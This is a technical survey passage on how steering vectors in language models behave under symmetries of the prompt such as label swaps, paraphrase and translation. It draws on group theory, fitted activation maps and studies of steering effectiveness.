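Four options have 24 possible orders, and the reorderings again form a group. Write $|G|$ for the number of elements. The average of all their matrices is

$$P = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\rho(g).$$

Multiplying $P$ by any matrix $\rho(k)$ only reorders the terms of the sum, so $\rho(k)P = P$ for every $k$. No symmetry therefore changes $Pv$, for any $v$. If no symmetry changes $v$ itself, every term of the average is $v$, and $Pv = v$. So $P$ projects each vector onto its invariant part. For a steering vector $v$, $Pv$ is the part we can add to every version of the prompt so that the two routes agree. When the group has two elements, $P$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(I + S)$ and $Pv$ is $v_{+}$.

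Let the four components of a vector measure its push towards each of the letters A to D, and let $v = (5, 1, 1, 1)$. Averaging $v$ over all 24 orders gives $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, which pushes equally towards all four letters and so doesn't change the answer. A fixed vector that commutes with every reordering cannot favour any letter. It can change the answer only by acting on something else, such as the content of the options, which later layers then match to a letter.

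### Schur's lemma

Ablation and many other interventions multiply the activation by a matrix $M$ instead of adding a vector. Such an intervention commutes with every symmetry if $M\rho(g) = \rho(g)M$ for all $g$. Schur's lemma limits which matrices satisfy this condition.

It needs two definitions. An invariant subspace is one that every $\rho(g)$ maps into itself. The vectors in it may move, but they never leave it. A representation is irreducible if it contains no smaller invariant subspace except the zero vector. Schur's lemma then has two parts:

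- A linear map from one irreducible representation to another that commutes with the group is either zero or invertible.
- Over the complex numbers, a commuting map from an irreducible representation to itself only multiplies every vector by the same number.

Activations consist of real numbers, for which the second part sometimes fails. The rotations of a plane, for instance, all commute with one another, but most of them do more than multiply every vector by the same number. For label swaps and reorderings, the second part does hold for real numbers.

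In the four-letter example, the space splits into two different irreducible representations, with one dimension for the overall level and three for the differences between letters. By the lemma, $M$ can only multiply the level by one number and the differences by another, so these two numbers determine all 16 of its entries. $M$ can weaken or remove all letter preferences together, but it cannot remove only the preference for A, because that would treat the reordered prompts differently.

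A real activation space contains many copies of each irreducible representation, and $M$ may mix copies of the same representation. This makes the restriction much looser for small groups. If 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions stay fixed under the label swap and 1,096 change sign, $M$ still has about 10.2 million free entries out of 16.8 million.

Ablating a single direction leaves much less choice. If $S$ preserves lengths, ablating $v$ commutes with the swap only when $v$ lies entirely in the part that the swap leaves unchanged or entirely in the part whose sign it flips. Ablating $(3, 1)$ therefore doesn't commute with the swap. Ablating $(0, 1)$, the pure letter preference, does commute, even though adding it does not.

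### Where language breaks the axioms

Some transformations of language do form groups in the mathematical sense. White and Cotterell studied SCAN, a toy task in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. Swapping "jump" and "run" in a command swaps the matching actions and changes nothing else. They built this symmetry into a network, so what it learned about one verb carried over to the others.

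The approach fails when a change of wording reorders whole phrases. Petrache and Trivedi (2024), in *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance for lexical tasks*, discuss the command "run left and walk", which means turn left, run, walk. Replacing "and" with "after" puts walking first, and no word-for-word exchange in the output can do that. They argue that language needs a broader idea of symmetry, in the form of rules about how phrases combine, and note that the definition of equivariance never uses the inverses that a group must have.

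Paraphrase fails to fit group theory at an even earlier step, because a group element must give one definite result and a text has many good paraphrases. Choosing a single paraphrasing program solves that problem, but the program must also have an inverse, so it must give different texts different paraphrases. If "How do I get coffee out of a shirt?" and "How can I get coffee out of a shirt?" both become "What removes coffee from a shirt?", nobody can tell from the result which question was the original.

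An inverse has to recover the actual original text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, call paraphrase and translation invertible because any text is a possible paraphrase of its own paraphrase, but this only makes the original one of many possible results. In their experiment, language models paraphrased a text 15 times in a row, each time starting from the latest version, and the texts settled into alternating between two similar wordings. In one example, the original has 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition". Round seven has them "dominating the minority", round eight "overpowering the minority", and round nine "dominating the minority" again. An invertible map can't enter a cycle from outside, because the first text it reached in the cycle would have two predecessors, one outside the cycle and one inside. The repetitions were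 close rather than exact, so the experiment doesn't prove that paraphrase isn't invertible. However, recovering the previous text from its paraphrase was also hard for the models at first, and became easy only once the cycle had set in.

Translation has a further difficulty, since one can't apply "translate from English into German" twice. One can instead define the change as "switch to the other language", which would give the same two-element group as the label swap if every round trip restored the text. But a German text that passes through English loses the choice between "du" and "Sie". When the same researchers had models translate paragraphs back and forth, each version had an average similarity of 0.87 to the one two steps earlier, where 1 means identical. That average leaves out the comparison with the original text, and the first round trip probably loses the most.

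### What survives without inverses

A monoid is a family of changes that includes doing nothing and every combination of its members, but may lack inverses. Any collection of fixed rewriting programs generates one. If each program has a matrix, running one program after another still corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The condition for adding a vector to commute with a rewording is also unchanged, and if adding the vector commutes with two rewordings, it commutes with one followed by the other.

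When a rewording has no inverse, averaging is not guaranteed to project an activation onto the part that the rewording leaves unchanged. Suppose a rewording keeps the first component of an activation and sets the second to zero. Averaging it with the identity turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, which the rewording would still change to $(1, 0)$. If the rewording had instead flipped the sign of the second component, as in the label swap, the average would have been $(1, 0)$, which the sign change leaves as it is.

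For linear systems, however, Sun shows that a change of input can discard any amount of information and still have a matching matrix. The matrix fails to exist only if the change brings back information that the activation had already dropped. In trained linear networks, the amount brought back correlated at −0.97 with how well the best matrix worked, compared with 0.50 for the number of dimensions kept. By analogy, translating from German to English should be the easier direction, even though it merges "du" and "Sie" into "you". Translating from English to German is harder if the translator chooses "du" for a reason that the English prompt doesn't contain.

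A weaker requirement is approximate equivariance. If a rewording moves $v$ by at most 10% of its length, the endpoints of the two routes differ by at most 10% of the push's length. These errors can add up, so two such rewordings in a row may move $v$ by 20%, even if neither stretches vectors. Petrache and Trivedi propose a comparable score for rules of language. It sums the edit distance between a rule's prediction and the actual output over all inputs, giving longer inputs exponentially less weight so that the sum stays finite.

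The most practical idea that carries over from group theory is averaging over a random sample. For a group whose matrices preserve lengths, an average over $m$ random elements typically leaves $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the unwanted part of the vector, so 16 rewordings leave about a quarter. Tahmasebi and Weber prove the stronger result that one random sample can work for every model and every way of reading its answers at once. The sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the group. A graph with 20 nodes can be relabelled in about $2 \times 10^{18}$ ways, but by their bound a sample of roughly 1,300 relabellings is enough to remove half of the unwanted variation with 95% confidence. For the 24 orders of four options, the bound gives 176, so it is better to use all 24. In their experiments the error stayed close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, far below the bound.

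They also tried paraphrases in place of exact symmetries, on the task of counting the connections in a graph from a written description. With 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time when they took a vote over 16 attempts at one description, and 92% when they took it over 16 relabelled descriptions. They had a second model, Phi-4-mini, reword the descriptions. It kept the graph correct in 88% of its rewordings at 12 nodes but in only 67% at 24. Even after they removed the faulty rewordings, averaging over paraphrases reached 87% on the larger graphs, while averaging over exact relabellings reached 100%. When Qwen reworded the descriptions itself, many of the rewordings were near duplicates, and voting over them improved accuracy by almost nothing.

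They averaged answers rather than steering vectors, but the arithmetic is the same. An average over paraphrases is limited by how accurate and varied the paraphraser is. Averaging also removes only what differs between versions. When asked whether a small graph contains a loop, the models leaned towards "yes" in every version, and voting made them less accurate. An averaged steering vector would likewise keep any confound that all the paraphrases share.

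### Symmetry inside trained models

Most evidence of symmetry in trained models comes from images, scientific data and simple sets of words, not from honesty or refusal. The study closest to ordinary language, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), covers months, years and places. It found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper calls this translation symmetry, where "translation" means a geometric shift, not translation between languages.

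They proved that it determines the geometry of word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that a simple model learns for each word from such counts. Apart from an overall scale, month number $k$ has the coordinates

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi k}{12},\; \dots\right),$$

where the sizes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ decrease. The first pair places the months on a circle. Moving on by one month rotates that pair by 30 degrees and the next by 60, which is a representation of a group with twelve elements. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in large language models both matched the prediction. The circle even survived when the researchers deleted all the counts of months appearing together, because seasonal words such as "ski" carry the same information.

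Averaging any vector in these planes over all twelve shifts gives zero, so adding a fixed nonzero vector within them does not commute with shifting the months forward by one. It shouldn't, because "April" and "May" mean different things. The result explains how a model arranges related concepts, but it does not show whether the direction for one concept stays the same when someone rewords the prompt.

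Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, built symmetry into a tool for interpreting activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features, each with a direction $D_i$ and a strength $z_i$. An ordinary one may need a separate feature for the same object at every angle. They assume instead that rotating an image keeps the strengths and moves the directions:

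$$h(gx) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)D_i.$$

Each $\rho(g)D_i$ is a transported vector. They tested this on drawings of shapes, photographs of galaxies and images of blood cells, using quarter turns and reflections. One learned matrix per basic transformation explained at least 97% of the variation in the transformed activations for shapes, 94% to 95% for galaxies and 88% to 89% for blood cells. As a baseline, assuming that the activations didn't change at all explained 91% to 92% for galaxies, and 95% for one of the models on shapes.

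Their features supported more accurate classifiers than those of other sparse autoencoders, often while reconstructing the activations less well. Sun found a more extreme case with colour changes in images, where a random rotation could beat a fitted matrix on a geometric score and still wreck the network's behaviour. Both results are reasons to judge a transported steering vector by its effect rather than by how well the matrix used to transport it fits.

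An earlier method, from Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), doesn't use a matrix. Gorton applied it to an early layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, using 16 rotations of each image and the mirror image of each rotation. For every feature, the method learns a separate direction for each of these 32 versions, all from the activation on the original image. Related features fell into recognisable families, such as curves. Comparing the directions also revealed each feature's own symmetry, since a curve detector matched itself only after a full turn and a line detector after half a turn. The list of directions grows with the number of versions, a drawback for large groups. But learning it requires no inverses, so paraphrases and translations of a prompt could in principle replace the rotated images. Gorton suggests extending the method beyond images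 but tested it only on images.

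## How a change of prompt or language moves a model's activations

Whether steering commutes with a change of input depends on the matrix $A$ and the offset $b$. Researchers can't read these directly from a model's weights, so they estimate them from examples. They run two versions of each item through the model, record one activation for each version, and find the $A$ and $b$ that best map the first set of activations to the second.

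### Fitting a map to pairs of activations

The method comes from Lenc and Vedaldi, who used it on image features. For images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a transformation $g$ such as a rotation, they chose $A$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(gx_i),\; A\,h(x_i) + b\big) + \lambda R(A),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of each prediction and $R$ penalises large or complicated matrices. The penalty matters because $A$ has so many entries. In one experiment it had about a million, and they had 1,000 training images. Without a penalty, the fitted map did badly on 1,000 new images. The best maps had only five nonzero entries in each row. That suits images, where a rotation mostly moves features from one place to another, but there is no obvious reason for a paraphrase to work that way.

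They then tested maps inside AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It misclassified 43% of ordinary images and 75% of the same images turned upside down. When they inserted a map after the first convolutional layer to undo the flip, the error on upside-down images fell to 43%. A map at the fifth layer only reduced it to 51%. Images mirrored left to right needed no map, since the error on them was 44% without one.

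They also found that, from the third layer on, maps fitted to reproduce the features did so more accurately than maps fitted to get the classifications right, but led to more misclassified images.

### A test that needs no fitted map

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid the fitting step. If a network is equivariant under a group of transformations, each transformation has an inverse, so the activations on the original and transformed inputs must determine each other exactly. They measure this with normalised mutual information,

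$$\text{NMI}(X, Y) = \frac{2\,I(X;Y)}{H(X) + H(Y)},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two activations, $H$ is the uncertainty about each and $I$ is the information they share. The score is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. A score below 1 rules out equivariance. A score of 1 leaves open whether the map between them is a matrix or an arbitrary lookup table.

They tested it on all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels. A filter that detects edges in one direction scored 0.195 when they rotated the images by 90 degrees. It scored 1 when they rotated them by 180 degrees, because a half turn only flips the sign of the filter's output. A measure of how closely the output rotates with the image would have given a large error at 180 degrees.

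The measure is unreliable on real activations because almost all of them are unique. When two lists contain only unique values, each value in one identifies its partner in the other, so even randomly shuffled pairs can get a perfect score. For large networks, the researchers therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among items in one version with the pattern in the other. CKA equals 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by rotation, reflection, uniform scaling or an offset. The researchers did not test language models, but on most of their tasks with images, grids and point clouds, training on rotated copies raised the CKA score.

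For steering, this test is both too strict and too lenient. A translation that loses information can bring the mutual information below 1 even if a matrix describes the change perfectly. A 90-degree rotation gives a CKA of 1 even if it turns the steering vector perpendicular to its original direction. CKA can show that the items keep their arrangement, but finding where one direction went requires fitting the map or recomputing the vector.

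### Asking a different question about the same text

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps to three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images, using three collections of texts and three of images. One collection has 1,920 short stories that combine eight emotions with eight topics. They gave a model each story twice, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They fitted the maps on four fifths of the stories and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth.

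They compared five kinds of map, each of which includes the ones above it as special cases.

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | $h + b$ | Moves every activation by the same vector |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | $cQh + b$ | Turns, mirrors or resizes the whole set |
| Axis scaling | $DQh + b$ | Stretches each axis by its own amount |
| Affine | $Ah + b$ | Mixes components freely |
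| Nonlinear | a small neural network | Bends the set |

They scored a map $f$ by the share of the change that it explains on the test items:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h(gx_i) - f(h(x_i))\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h(gx_i) - h(x_i)\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 0 means that the map predicts no better than assuming that nothing moved.

Changing the question moved activations by roughly 1% to 10% of their length in the early layers, and by between a third and the full length in the last layers. The offset explained the largest share of the change and dominated in early layers. The affine map's free mixing of dimensions explained the next largest share, mostly in middle and late layers. A neural network explained little more than the affine map. The offset explained somewhat less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of the other two language models.

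A large share for the offset is encouraging for steering, since a pure offset leaves steering vectors unchanged, but a rotation can account for little of the change in activations and still turn those vectors. Suppose activations have two components, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal frequency, and the change of input rotates them by 90 degrees and adds $b = (10, 0)$. The offset contributes 100 to the average squared change and the rotation contributes 4, so the offset explains 96% of the change, even though the rotation turns every steering vector perpendicular to its original direction.

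The small number of stories also limits what one can learn about $A$. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, and four fifths of the stories is 1,536, so there are at least 2,561 dimensions in which the activations for those stories do not vary. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the affine map by ridge regression, which favours small entries in $A$, so $A$ sends every vector in those dimensions to zero. This does not harm predictions for similar stories. But anyone who used $A$ to transport an honesty vector would lose any part of the vector that lay in those dimensions, and might wrongly conclude that the change of question had weakened honesty.

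### What the mapped activation does to the answer

A mapping that explains the change in activations may not reproduce its effect. To test the effect, Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted the mapped activation into a run on the first question, just as they had inserted the exact activation to find the ceiling.

The first check was whether the mapped activations had the arrangement that the second question produces, with stories of the same emotion close together, for instance. An offset leaves all distances between items the same, and a rotation with uniform scaling cannot change which distances are larger, so neither could pass. Axis scaling could have passed, but it improved the arrangement only a little. The affine map was the first to come close to the target, and the nonlinear map improved on it by less than it had improved on axis scaling.

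The offset alone was enough to change the answers considerably, and each more flexible map brought them closer to the second question's answers. In sample outputs from LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images and text, the first question was "Are there people in this image?" and the second was "How many people are in this image?" The offset turned every "yes" in the sample into a number, usually the number the model gives when the second question's actual activation is put in. But the offset left "no" answers unchanged, while the rotation with scaling turned them into "0" or an equivalent.

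The contrast is sharper when the first question has nothing to do with the image. With "What is the capital of France?", the model answered "Paris" for all seven sample images. Adding the offset changed all seven answers to "two". The rotation with scaling gave "five" and "four" for the images where the actual activation gave those answers, and it matched on two or three of the others, depending on how one reads the answers. So the activation at the last token already contained information about the number of people, but in directions that the later layers did not use for counting. The offset made the model answer with a number, but getting the right number required a map that rearranged the components. Additive steering is also an offset, so it plausibly has the same limitation, though these are only a handful of examples chosen to illustrate the method.

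### Rewording the question

In an appendix, Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested a change that comes closer to preserving meaning. They wrote three paraphrases of the second question, fitted a map from the activations for the first question to those for each paraphrase, and tested how well each map predicted the activations for the second question's original wording. They did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the emotional stories and for LLaVA-OneVision on photographs rendered in the styles of different painters.

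For Llama, the maps fitted on paraphrases did almost as well as maps fitted on the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA, they came close mainly in the deeper layers. The researchers conclude that early layers are more sensitive to a prompt's surface form, which makes sense because the model has done less to combine the words into a meaning by that point.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the pattern, because it divides the error by the distance between the activations for the two questions, and that distance is smallest in early layers. The same absolute difference between two wordings therefore counts for much more in layer 2 than in layer 20.

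The experiment shows that three ways of asking about emotion produce activations more similar to each other than to those produced by a question about topic. This is useful evidence for stability under paraphrase, but it comes from only two pairings of model and dataset. The experiment also doesn't estimate the $A$ for paraphrase, because it includes no map from one wording of the emotion question to another. Two wordings could produce activations that are close on this scale but still differ in a direction that matters for refusal.

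In the same appendix, the researchers fitted maps for Llama on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles. The offset explained much less of the change in deeper layers. Transfer in the other direction worked better. An offset $b$ that looks constant on one collection of texts can therefore be partly a property of those texts, which is a reason not to reuse it on other material.

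### Why individual words seem to move in their own directions

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the idea of a common offset. They studied 23 base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 English words in a neutral phrase, "Thinking of the following concept:", and in five others, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by". For each word, they subtracted its activation in the neutral phrase from its activation in another phrase.

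They found that each word moved by a different amount and in a different direction. In the four models for which they report this statistic, the leading principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most variation among the displacements, explained only 7% to 15% of it. They conclude that no single vector captures what context does to a concept, and that steering with one vector is a useful approximation that leaves out meaningful structure.

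The percentage can't be compared with Cheng and Kriegeskorte's scores because it excludes the average displacement. Principal components describe variation around the average. If every word moved by the same long vector plus a short one in a random direction, the long vector would explain nearly all of the movement. But the analysis would subtract that vector, and no component of the remaining variation would stand out.

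In the same four models, the typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was about 38 to 50 degrees (a mean squared angle of 0.43 to 0.75 in radians). Unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 90 degrees apart. A displacement at 50 degrees has 64% of its length along the average direction, and one at 38 degrees has 79%. The words' displacements therefore have a substantial part in common, but they are far from identical.

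Other differences between the studies also favour a larger offset in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's.

| | Cheng and Kriegeskorte | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The question about a text or image | The phrase before a word |
| Items | 1,000 to 1,920 passages or images per collection | About 1,000 words |
| Where they measure | The last token of the prompt, which is the same for every item | The word itself, which differs for every item |
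| What the score counts | The whole change, including the average | Variation around the average |

The choice of token probably matters a lot. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to answer, and a new question calls for a new kind of answer whatever the story is about. Much of the change in activations there is therefore likely to be common to all stories. At the word itself, the model combines the phrase with the word's meaning, so asking about the feelings a word evokes probably changes the activations for "carpet" and "hope" in less similar ways.

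The results of Hu and colleagues count against a pure offset, but not against an affine map, which applies the same matrix and offset to every item. If an affine map moves $h$ to $Ah + b$, the displacement is $(A - I)h + b$, which depends on $h$ unless $A$ is the identity. Words with similar activations will then move in similar ways. Hu and colleagues did not fit such a map, but they found regularities consistent with one. More abstract words moved in more varied directions, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The team could also predict part of the displacement of unseen words in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models from similarities between displacements in a Qwen model, even after subtracting the average displacement.

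Apart from the appendix on paraphrases, neither study directly shows what happens when a prompt changes but keeps its meaning. Asking about emotion instead of topic gives the model a different task, and asking it to think about a word's associations gives it a different framing. The experiments show that one map can describe a larger change fairly well. A paraphrase should presumably be easier to describe, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it disturbs a particular concept direction.

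### A change of language as an offset

Translation does aim to preserve meaning, and here researchers have mostly tested the simplest map. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, computed a language vector by running a model on the same questions in English and in another language, averaging the activations over all tokens, and taking the mean difference. In terms of the affine map, this vector is

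$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(gx_i) - h(x_i)\big) = (A - I)\,\bar{h} + b,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average English activation. It equals $b$ if $A$ is the identity. One can compute a language vector for any $A$, though, so its existence doesn't show that translation is a pure offset. What counts is how well it stands in for a real change of language.

To test that, they gave models six worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. They added the language vector, usually to the tokens of the examples, to try to make the English examples act like examples in the question's language. They tested three models on two sets of math word problems and one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, covering 19 languages in all. Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and task, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points.

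The largest gain was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy over 12 languages on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Treatment of the English examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Add a random vector | 62.4% |
| Add the vector of the most distant language | 62.1% |
| Add the vector of the nearest language | 63.6% |
| Add the language's own vector | 65.9% |
| Have the model translate them | 66.1% |
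| Replace them with examples in the target language | 68.2% |

The language's own vector did about as well as having the model translate the examples, and closed about two thirds of the gap to examples with questions in the target language. Part of this gain has nothing to do with language. Kirtane and Huang used whichever layer, steering strength and tokens worked best on separate validation questions, and with that much choice even a random vector gained 1.4 points. The remaining 3.4 points are better evidence of an offset specific to the language.

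Transfer between languages was weaker, and weakest between distant ones. The Catalan vector gave 71.4% accuracy on Galician, close to the 73.8% from Galician's own vector, while the Chinese vector lowered accuracy on Basque from 32.1% to 27.4%. On average, vectors from the nearest language beat those from the most distant by only 1.5 points. With 84 test questions per language, that is 15 questions out of about a thousand, so this is at best weak evidence that transfer depends on how close the languages are.

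In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) instead added a vector that moves activations for another language towards the English ones. They also found that a vector transferred better between languages with similar activations. They learned their vectors in two ways. The first minimised the squared distance between the shifted activations and the English ones, for which the best constant vector is the mean difference. The second made English responses more likely than responses in the original language, without requiring the activations to match. On MGSM with the multilingual model Aya-23-8B, the first method raised accuracy from 32.6% to 35.7% and the second raised it to 38.6%. As with Lenc and Vedaldi's image features, matching the activations did not give the best result. Mahmoud and colleagues also note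 that a fixed vector applies the same shift to every prompt, and suggest learning a separate vector for each token.

In *SteerEval*, Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese towards English, using 500 translated sentence pairs, and found them largely similar. When they used the vectors to improve models that grade summaries, the average of all five often worked better than the vector for the summary's own language. The gains were small. For Russian summaries graded by Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.270 to 0.276 with the Russian vector and to 0.281 with the average.

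The method itself makes the vectors somewhat similar, because each has the English average at one end. If the averages for English, Russian and Turkish were three unrelated vectors of equal length, the vectors from Russian to English and from Turkish to English would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Averaging over languages keeps this common part and weakens what is particular to each. The common part may be enough to move activations closer to English, as Casola and colleagues aimed to do. Kirtane and Huang wanted to move from English to a specific language, and the part particular to that language is what distinguishes it from the others.

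All three groups judged an offset mainly by its effect on a task, which doesn't measure how much of the change in activations the offset leaves unexplained. Other papers fit a full matrix. *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention* (2024) fits one matrix per layer by least squares on translated sentences, then uses it to move activations from one language towards another. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) also learns a matrix for each language, written as the identity plus a correction. For additive steering, only this correction matters, because it determines the gap between steering before the change of language and steering after it. A matrix fitted on ordinary sentences can estimate that gap reliably only if those sentences vary along the steering vector, so a corpus for checking a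 refusal vector would need to include requests that the model refuses.

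## Why the same steering vector has different effects in different contexts

Steering can change the answers by different amounts before and after a change of wording, even when that change leaves the concept direction the same ($Av = v$). The effect of steering depends on what the later layers respond to at that point in the text and on which words the model was already likely to write.

### Three factors

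Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, express the effect of a steering vector as a product of three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability $q$ of the tokens that express it. For refusal, these include "cannot" and "won't". Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The later layers turn the activation $h$ into a score for each token, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p$. A small push $v$ changes the logits by roughly $Jv$, where $J$ again records how strongly the output responds to each component of the activation. The concept's probability then changes by

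$$\Delta q \approx \sum_i p_i\,(r_i - q)\,(Jv)_i = \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv).$$

This is the covariance between $r$ and $Jv$, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, so the push helps only if it raises the concept's tokens more than their competitors. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, which gives the three factors:

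$$\Delta q \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity measures how much the push changes the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. It is close to zero if the direction has almost no effect on the later layers. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so it depends only on $q$, the probability of the concept's tokens before steering. It is highest, at 0.5, when $q$ is one half, and falls to 0.1 when $q$ is 0.01 or 0.99. Alignment is a correlation, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A push that makes "Certainly" more likely at the expense of "Sure" has capacity but no alignment with refusal, and one that favours both of them over "cannot" has negative alignment.

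Both $J$ and $p$ depend on the prompt, so a new wording can change all three factors without moving the concept direction.

### How much the factors vary

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had GPT-4.1-mini continue 304 open-ended sentence beginnings, sometimes expressing a concept and sometimes neutrally, and computed difference-in-means vectors and probes from these continuations.

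Very few directions had much capacity. In the median case, the output's sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions. The sensitive directions also differed between contexts. Difference-in-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random vectors and 26% more than probes.

The context seems to limit which tokens a steering vector can make more likely. As long as the steered text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random vectors showed the same pattern, so the limit doesn't seem to come from the vector.

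To study alignment, they took eight neutral contexts for each concept and computed the direction that would best promote the concept in each. In most of the models, the best directions for one concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. Different directions can have the same effect, so they also tested each direction in another context, where it had only 10% to 40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction. The percentages were higher in later layers.

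A shared direction is better than it looks from these numbers. If every pair of best directions has a cosine of 0.2, their average over many contexts has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ with each of them. A vector averaged over many prompts can therefore work moderately well in all of them, even though a direction tuned to one context transfers badly to another.

A steering vector's effect also depends on which token it is added to. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a vector for "green" had an alignment of 0.14 at the last token and 0.88 at the earlier token "green". The last token had more capacity, but by the first-order formula, adding the vector at "green" was still 3.2 times as effective at making the model answer "green" as adding it at the last token. A paraphrase that reorders the sentences might therefore change where a vector works best.

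Shafran and Geva tested how the factors combine by steering 16,000 passages of web text and comparing the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The effect is a product of the factors, so it has to shrink when one of them does. The new findings are that the factors vary this much in ordinary text and that a formula for tiny pushes remains useful for larger ones.

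The contexts in all these experiments differ in meaning. One passage might describe a holiday and the next a tax return, and there is no reason to expect the same steering vector to promote trust equally in both. The results show how commutation can fail after the steered layer, but not how often it fails when only the wording changes. Two paraphrases should have more similar $J$ and $p$ than two unrelated texts, but we don't know how much more similar.

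In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found similar variation when they removed features instead of adding vectors. They removed the same sparse-autoencoder feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction when removed. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects than features involved in operations such as copying an earlier word. But the effect of removing a copying feature should vary, because the word to copy depends on the prompt. Variation in the logits is a failure of commutation only when it differs from $T$, the change of output that matches the change of input.

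### Probes that the later layers respond to

A probe can detect a concept along a direction that the later layers don't use. Sadeghi and Becker show how this happens in one standard kind of probe, which multiplies the difference in class means by the inverse of the within-class covariance. This gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little, whether or not those directions affect the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two directions each detected a concept almost perfectly, yet had cosines of only 0.12 and −0.06 with the direction used to change the model's behaviour.

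Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes within the 128 directions that had the highest average capacity. These causal probes steered better than ordinary probes, with median improvements of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Median accuracy in detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, the causal probes often did no better than the usual difference in means. They also rely on capacity averaged over many contexts, so they don't adapt to the individual prompt.

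### The same push from different starting points

Differences in responsiveness alone can make the same vector look strong on one wording and weak on another. The log-odds of an event with probability $q$ are $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Suppose a steering vector adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt.

| Probability of refusal before | After adding 2 to the log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
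| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal raises the probability of refusal from 0.50 to 0.88 on one version of a request, but only from 0.01 to 0.07 on a paraphrase that the model rarely refuses. Comparing the probabilities would suggest that the vector fails on the paraphrase, even though it changes the log-odds by the same amount. Log-odds are better for testing whether the model responds to the vector in the same way, but a developer who needs the model to refuse will care more that it still refuses the paraphrase only 7% of the time. Because the change in probability depends on the starting probability, a vector that removes refusal can also have little effect in a language where the model already seldom refuses.

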